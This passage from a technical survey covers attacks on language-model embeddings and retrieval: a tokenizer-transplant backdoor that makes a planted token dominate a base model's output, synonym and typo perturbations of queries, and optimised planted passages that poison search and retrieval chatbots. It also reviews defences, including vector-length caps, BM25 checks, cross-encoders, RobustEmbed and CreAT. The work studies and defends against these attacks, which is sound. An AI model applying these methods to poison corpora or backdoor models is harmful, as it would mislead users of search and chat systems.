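$$x_{\text{donor}}\approx\sum_j\beta_j e_j^{\text{donor}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{\text{base}}=\sum_j\beta_j e_j^{\text{base}}$$

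For example, *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) breaks down the Portuguese word "várias" into eight tokens, including "varias", "varios" and "diversas".

The same weights can give very different results in the two models. Suppose two shared tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) in the donor, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the base. Weights of 5 and −5 give (0, −0.5) in the donor but (5, −5) in the base, which is about 14 times as long.

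Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this effect in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* to plant a token that does nothing in the donor model but appears constantly in the base model's output. They chose weights that point the new vector towards the average of the base model's final internal vectors. The model scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the current internal vector, so the planted token scores high in almost any context. Transplanting the token activates the attack, so no trigger word is needed.

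In 10 of the 20 pairs of small models tested, the token appeared in at least half of the base model's answers on one or more sets of prompts, and in no more than 5% of the donor model's answers. A single Gemma 2 donor worked against 13 base models from five families, although each base model needed its own planted row. On eight of these base models, the token appeared in over 99% of answers on average. The attacker chooses the text the token displays, so it could be an insult or an inconspicuous tag.

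The planted rows looked statistically ordinary in the donor, and a standard scanner for unusual tokens missed them in all 20 pairs. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, suppressed the token mainly on prompts similar to the new training data, and the token still appeared in more than 87% of outputs on Wikipedia text. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers quarantine or test the new rows after a transplant, before deploying the combined model.

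## Perturbed inputs to sentence and passage encoders

Many search tools, and chatbots that look up documents before answering, rely on sentence and passage encoders. An attacker can manipulate an encoder's output through its inputs, without planting a backdoor. Changing a few words of a query can move its vector away from those of the relevant passages, and an attacker can add a passage whose vector is close to those of many queries.

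### From negative sampling to InfoNCE

Like word2vec, encoders learn by pulling observed pairs together and pushing other pairs apart, but their pairs consist of whole texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Developers who have no labelled pairs can make a pair by running the same sentence through the network twice with different units randomly switched off, which gives two slightly different vectors.

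The usual loss is called InfoNCE. In a batch of $N$ pairs, let $z_i$ be the vector of text $i$ and $z_i^+$ the vector of its partner. The loss for text $i$ is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(z_i,z_j^+)/\tau}}$$

The partners of the other texts in the batch serve as noise. Negative sampling classifies each pair separately, but InfoNCE only ranks the true partner above the other candidates, like the ranking version of NCE, so a constant added to all of a text's scores cancels out. A text turns up as noise about as often as it occurs in the training pairs, so the best score for texts $x$ and $y$ is again the PMI, up to a constant that depends on $x$:

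$$\frac{\cos(z_x,z_y)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+\text{constant}(x)$$

A cosine can't exceed 1, whereas word2vec's dot products have no limit. Dividing the cosines by the temperature $\tau$ expands them to a useful range. Suppose the right passage has a cosine of 0.8 with the question, a close rival 0.7 and an unrelated passage 0.2. With $\tau=1$, their probabilities are 41%, 37% and 22%. With $\tau=0.05$, they are 88%, 12% and less than 0.001%. Training pushes each wrong candidate away in proportion to its probability, so a low temperature makes training act mostly on close rivals.

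The exact formula for word swaps in CBOW doesn't apply to sentence and passage encoders, so attackers have to estimate a swap's effect from gradients or measure it by running the encoder on the changed text.

### Rewording a query or sentence

Even one random change to a query can make retrieval much worse. Li and colleagues altered queries for eight encoders and measured how much the quality of the top ten results fell. On MS MARCO, whose web queries average six words, replacing one word with a synonym lowered quality by 22–27%. A typo lowered it by about 42% for Contriever, an older encoder based on BERT, but by only 6–12% for three general-purpose encoders built from large language models. Paraphrasing the whole query lowered quality by 13–20% on MS MARCO and by about 3% on HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words. Li and colleagues suggest that longer queries contain enough other clues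 to make up for the change.

Some of these losses come from poor substitutes. In one example, "come out" becomes "arriving out", which is not a fair test of how well an encoder handles synonyms. However, the program picked the changes without regard to their effect, while an attacker would choose the most damaging ones.

In *RobustEmbed*, Rafiei Asl, Blanco and Takabi (2023) tested such deliberate attacks on SimCSE, an encoder trained on pairs of the same sentence. Five published attacks, which search for damaging word changes, distorted its similarity scores for 23% to 32% of sentence pairs. Attacks succeeded more often after the encoder was fine-tuned for classification and similar tasks, at average rates of 49% to 76%.

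Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues demonstrated the opposite attack by training a model to replace as many of a document's tokens as possible while keeping its vector close to the original. The result is nonsense to a reader, but the search model treats it much like the original document.

### Passages that match many queries

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed that one planted passage can rank high for many questions at once. The attacker collects sample queries $Q$ and looks for a passage with vector $a$ that has the highest average score:

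$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}q\cdot a=\bar q\cdot a$$

The right-hand side contains only the average query vector $\bar q$, so the attacker has one target, however many queries there are. To cover more varied queries, Zhong and colleagues grouped those with similar vectors and wrote one passage for each group. They started from an ordinary passage and used HotFlip's gradient estimate to replace its tokens one at a time.

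A single 50-token passage, added to the 2.7 million in the Natural Questions collection, reached Contriever's top 20 results for 84.2% of questions the attacker had not seen. On four other encoders, a single passage reached the top 20 for at most 1% of questions, but 500 passages succeeded on at least half of the questions for every encoder. Fifty passages written against Contriever using questions from Natural Questions also succeeded on 94.1% of queries in a financial collection.

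#### A stronger attack

The 2023 method optimises tokens, but an attacker can only post text, and some token sequences change when they are converted to text and tokenised again. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, discard such sequences during the search. Their method also averages the gradient over many random variants of the passage, so that the gradient better predicts the effect of large changes, and replaces up to 20 tokens per round. In one test, the full method succeeded on 84.6% of queries, compared with 74.4% without the token check and 71.2% without the averaging.

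Each of their passages opens with a fixed message the attacker wants people to read and continues with about 100 optimised tokens. They added these to the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO and counted how often at least one reached the top ten for unseen queries. The table gives the average success rate for queries about one topic, such as vaccines or iPhones, and the success rate for queries on any subject.

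| Encoder | Similarity measure | One topic, 1 passage | One topic, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
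| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

When the attacker knew the exact query, one passage ranked first every time on all nine encoders.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated how well the attack would do if the attacker could place vectors exactly at the average of each group of queries. For attacks on one topic, their real passages achieved most of that success, so having to write real text limits this attacker only slightly. An attacker who may only swap synonyms has far fewer directions to choose from than one who can write 100 tokens of nonsense.

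In a test with a made-up phone brand, ten optimised advertisements reached the top ten for 76.2% of shopping queries, while ten ordinary ones never did. Ben-Tov and Sharif also inserted passages built from MS MARCO queries into the text of the Harry Potter books and loaded it into an open-source chat program. The program retrieved a planted passage for 65% of 20 questions about Harry, and 35% of its answers were negative about him, compared with none when the passages were absent.

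#### Newer encoders

Li and colleagues ran a version of the 2023 attack on newer encoders, with 50 planted passages of 50 tokens each. The table shows the share of unseen queries for which a planted passage reached the top 20 results. All but the first two encoders are based on large language models.

| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
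| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Within one model family, larger encoders seem to resist the attack better. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 25.1% of queries with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder and on 11.0% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues could not explain GTE's perfect record, partly because its developers haven't published the details of its training.

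These low figures may be partly due to a weak attack. With their stronger method, Ben-Tov and Sharif found the small Qwen3 encoder and a different GTE model about as vulnerable as the average encoder in their main test. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports near-perfect success on a financial collection against encoders ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's and Voyage's commercial models, and concludes that stronger encoders are no safer. The number of passages already relevant to the query made more difference, and a planted text was less likely to be retrieved when the collection contained many of them.

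#### What the attacker needs to know

Planted passages rarely work on an encoder other than the one they were written for. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% even between closely related encoders. Li and colleagues found that every transfer between two different encoders succeeded on less than 1% of queries. Keeping the encoder secret may therefore help, though Li and colleagues warn that an attacker could do better by first training a copy of it, which they didn't test. Many systems also use public encoders such as MiniLM, for which Ben-Tov and Sharif counted over 300 million downloads.

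An attacker who can see similarity scores doesn't need the encoder's weights. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) started with a 256-character string of colons and spaces and changed one character at a time, keeping each change that raised the string's cosine similarity to a chosen query. The program rejected any string containing a word of three or more letters from the query. After 50,000 attempts per query, the strings looked like random punctuation and fragments of letters, but their average score was higher than that of the best relevant passage in 32 of 35 combinations of encoder and collection. In 28 of them, the typical string ranked first in the whole collection.

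Random strings almost never did this, so the search is essential. For three of the encoders, the strings found by the search beat the best relevant passage on 20.5% of queries after 1,000 attempts and on 88.6% after 50,000. A service that limits the number of requests, or shows results without scores, would make this search harder.

### Why some encoders are easier to attack

#### Vector length

When a retriever scores passages by dot product, an attacker can raise a passage's score for many queries at once by making its vector longer. The passages planted to attack Contriever had unusually long vectors. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of passage vectors, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, and the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 fell from 56.7% to 53.4%.

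Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product encoders are more vulnerable, but their results clearly support this only for the two Contriever models. Arctic and E5 use cosine similarity and were easier to attack on a single topic than ANCE and mMPNet, which use dot products. ANCE ends with a normalisation layer, which probably keeps its vectors at similar lengths. Contriever also has weaknesses unrelated to vector length. When Gupta scored it by cosine, which ignores length, the meaningless strings still scored higher than the best relevant passage on 67% to 99% of queries, depending on the collection.

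#### Training

Contriever learned from unlabelled text, and Contriever-MS is the same encoder after further training on labelled MS MARCO questions. That training lowered the success rate of an attack with 100 planted passages from 93.6% to 53.9%. In the 2023 experiment on Natural Questions, it lowered the success rate of an attack with a single passage from 84.2% to 0.5%. Training on labelled pairs seems to help, though less against a stronger attack. None of these studies trained the same encoder with two different losses, so we can't tell from them whether InfoNCE itself makes an encoder more or less vulnerable.

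#### The spread of the vectors

In some encoders, all vectors point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. Before any optimisation, Gupta's row of colons had an average cosine of 0.74 with E5's queries, compared with 0.84 for the best relevant passages. With the encoder BGE-base, the figures were 0.57 and 0.80.

A simple model suggests why this could help an attacker. Suppose every vector has length 1 and combines a direction shared by all texts with a part of its own at right angles to it. Let $c$ be the average cosine between unrelated texts, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between the own parts of a query and a real passage. The real passage scores $c+(1-c)\rho$. A planted passage that points exactly along the shared direction scores $\sqrt c$ with every query, and it wins if

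$$\rho<\frac{\sqrt c}{1+\sqrt c}$$

The planted vector outscores every passage with $\rho$ below 0.47 when $c=0.80$, and every passage with $\rho$ below 0.27 when $c=0.14$. If the encoder uses dot products, a long enough planted vector outscores every passage whenever $c$ is above zero.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that encoders that use cosine similarity were easier to attack when their vectors were more concentrated. Li and colleagues' results partly agree. Leaving out Contriever, they found a correlation of 0.91 between average cosine and attack success on MS MARCO, but they don't report a similarly clear link on the other two collections. For synonym changes, the correlation was 0.97 on MS MARCO and 0.85 on Natural Questions. Each of these correlations comes from only seven encoders, which differ in many other ways.

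Li and colleagues didn't try the poisoning attack on the encoder they had trained to spread out its vectors. That training didn't consistently help against altered queries, but the simple model predicts that it would help more against planted passages.

### Filters and other ways of scoring

Planted passages often read like gibberish, and GPT-2's probabilities separated Zhong and colleagues' passages from real ones almost perfectly. Ben-Tov and Sharif then added fluency to the attack's objective. On E5, this version kept most of its success after a filter removed every passage less fluent than the least fluent real one.

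Limiting vector length was a more effective defence. An attack on Contriever-MS designed to stay under the limit reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries, compared with nearly all queries without the limit. This defence is only useful for dot-product encoders, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

Another option is to check the encoder's results with a different search method, such as BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the query. BM25 ranked none of Zhong and colleagues' planted passages in its top 20. But it offers little protection when the attacker knows the query. In one of Gupta's tests, a passage that only repeated the query's words outscored the best relevant passage on 96.9% of queries with E5, and BM25 ranked it first for 98.8%. BM25 is more useful against passages aimed at many queries, since one passage can't contain the words of all of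 them.

ColBERT, which stores a vector for every token instead of one per passage, is more resistant to these attacks but still vulnerable. Fifty planted passages of 250 tokens reached its top 20 for 20.1% of questions. On its successor, ColBERTv2, Gupta's strings scored higher on average than the best relevant passages in only two of seven collections. A cross-encoder, which reads the query and passage together, scored the real passage higher in 94.4% of pairs. This is encouraging for systems that re-rank their first results with a cross-encoder, although it was a one-off test on pairs rather than a full search.

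### RobustEmbed

Developers can train the encoder to give similar vectors to a text and its perturbed version instead of filtering inputs. RobustEmbed adds such perturbations to the InfoNCE contrastive loss. It takes two versions of a sentence's word vectors, $X$ and $X^+$, which differ only in the units that dropout switches off at random. It then looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes $X+\delta$ hard to match with $X^+$.

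The fast gradient method takes a single step, but RobustEmbed takes several, recalculating the gradient $g$ of the contrastive loss each time. It follows two rules:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\!\left(\delta+\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta+\beta\,\text{sign}(g)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes, and $\Pi$ brings the perturbation back within a fixed size limit whenever it gets too large. The final $\delta$ is a weighted average of the two results. If $L(x,\{y\})$ is the InfoNCE loss for matching $x$ with its partners $y$, the encoder learns to reduce

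$$L\big(X,\{X^+,\,X+\delta\}\big)+\gamma\,L\big(X+\delta,\{X^+\}\big)$$

The first term sums the similarities to both partners, so the encoder could satisfy it by matching $X^+$ alone. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, requires the perturbed sentence to match as well.

Rafiei Asl and colleagues fine-tuned three BERT-based encoders on seven tasks and attacked them with five methods that change words or letters. RobustEmbed was not trained on any of these attacks. The table gives the attacks' average success rates, so lower is better.

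| Attack | SimCSE | USCAL | RobustEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.6% | 56.7% | 38.0% |
| TextBugger | 48.9% | 33.4% | 21.0% |
| PWWS | 60.7% | 46.8% | 29.1% |
| BAE | 70.2% | 53.8% | 34.8% |
| BERTAttack | 75.5% | 58.6% | 39.6% |

RobustEmbed also did slightly better on unaltered text. Its average correlation with human similarity judgements, multiplied by 100, was 77.5, compared with 76.3 for USCAL and 76.1 for SimCSE. The attacks on similarity scores succeeded 8–14% of the time against RobustEmbed, compared with 23–32% against SimCSE.

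RobustEmbed's results are better evidence than most earlier work on perturbed vectors, because the attacks used real words. They also suggest that an encoder can become more robust without spreading its vectors more evenly. RobustEmbed's vectors were about as evenly spread as a competing encoder's, but its matching pairs were closer together.

Rafiei Asl and colleagues argue that an attacker can't adapt to their method, RobustEmbed, because it perturbs vectors and the encoder accepts only text. But an attacker who has the encoder could still use its gradients to choose real words, as HotFlip does. They also didn't compare RobustEmbed with training on altered texts, which protected BERT classifiers better than training on perturbed vectors did in experiments by Altinisik and colleagues.

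### CreAT

Perturbations that raise a classifier's loss may hardly change the output of the encoder beneath it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, measured this in BERT. On two harder tasks, understanding dialogue and choosing a sensible ending for a story, ordinary adversarial perturbations fooled the final classifier but moved the encoder's output little more than random noise did. On the story-ending task, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%.

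Their method, CreAT, chooses a perturbation that also changes the encoder's output. Let $h(x)$ be that output, and let $D$ measure how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. CreAT looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;D(x+\delta)-\kappa\cos\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big)$$

A larger $\kappa$ puts more weight on moving the output. With $\kappa=0$, this is ordinary adversarial training. The model then trains on the original and perturbed inputs with equal weight.

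CreAT raised BERT's average score on five tasks from 56.3 to 58.3, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 55.5. Wu and colleagues also used CreAT in a further round of pre-training, in which the model predicts hidden words, and then fine-tuned the model normally. This raised BERT's average accuracy on AdvGLUE, a set of test questions altered to fool language models, from 35.4% to 39.1%. The same pre-training without perturbations gave 36.4%, so the perturbations account for most of the gain.

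The average for DeBERTa, a larger model, rose from 59.1 to 61.1, but its accuracy on one of the reasoning tasks fell from 78.9% to 72.0%. AdvGLUE's questions are fixed in advance, so they don't test how CreAT would do against someone searching for its remaining weaknesses.

RobustEmbed and CreAT make an encoder less sensitive to small changes in a text, but neither is designed to stop planted passages. A planted passage doesn't have to resemble any real text, so even a very stable encoder can place it next to thousands of queries. Training the encoder to reject planted passages is more direct, and it lowered the attack's success rate in the preliminary experiment by Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues.
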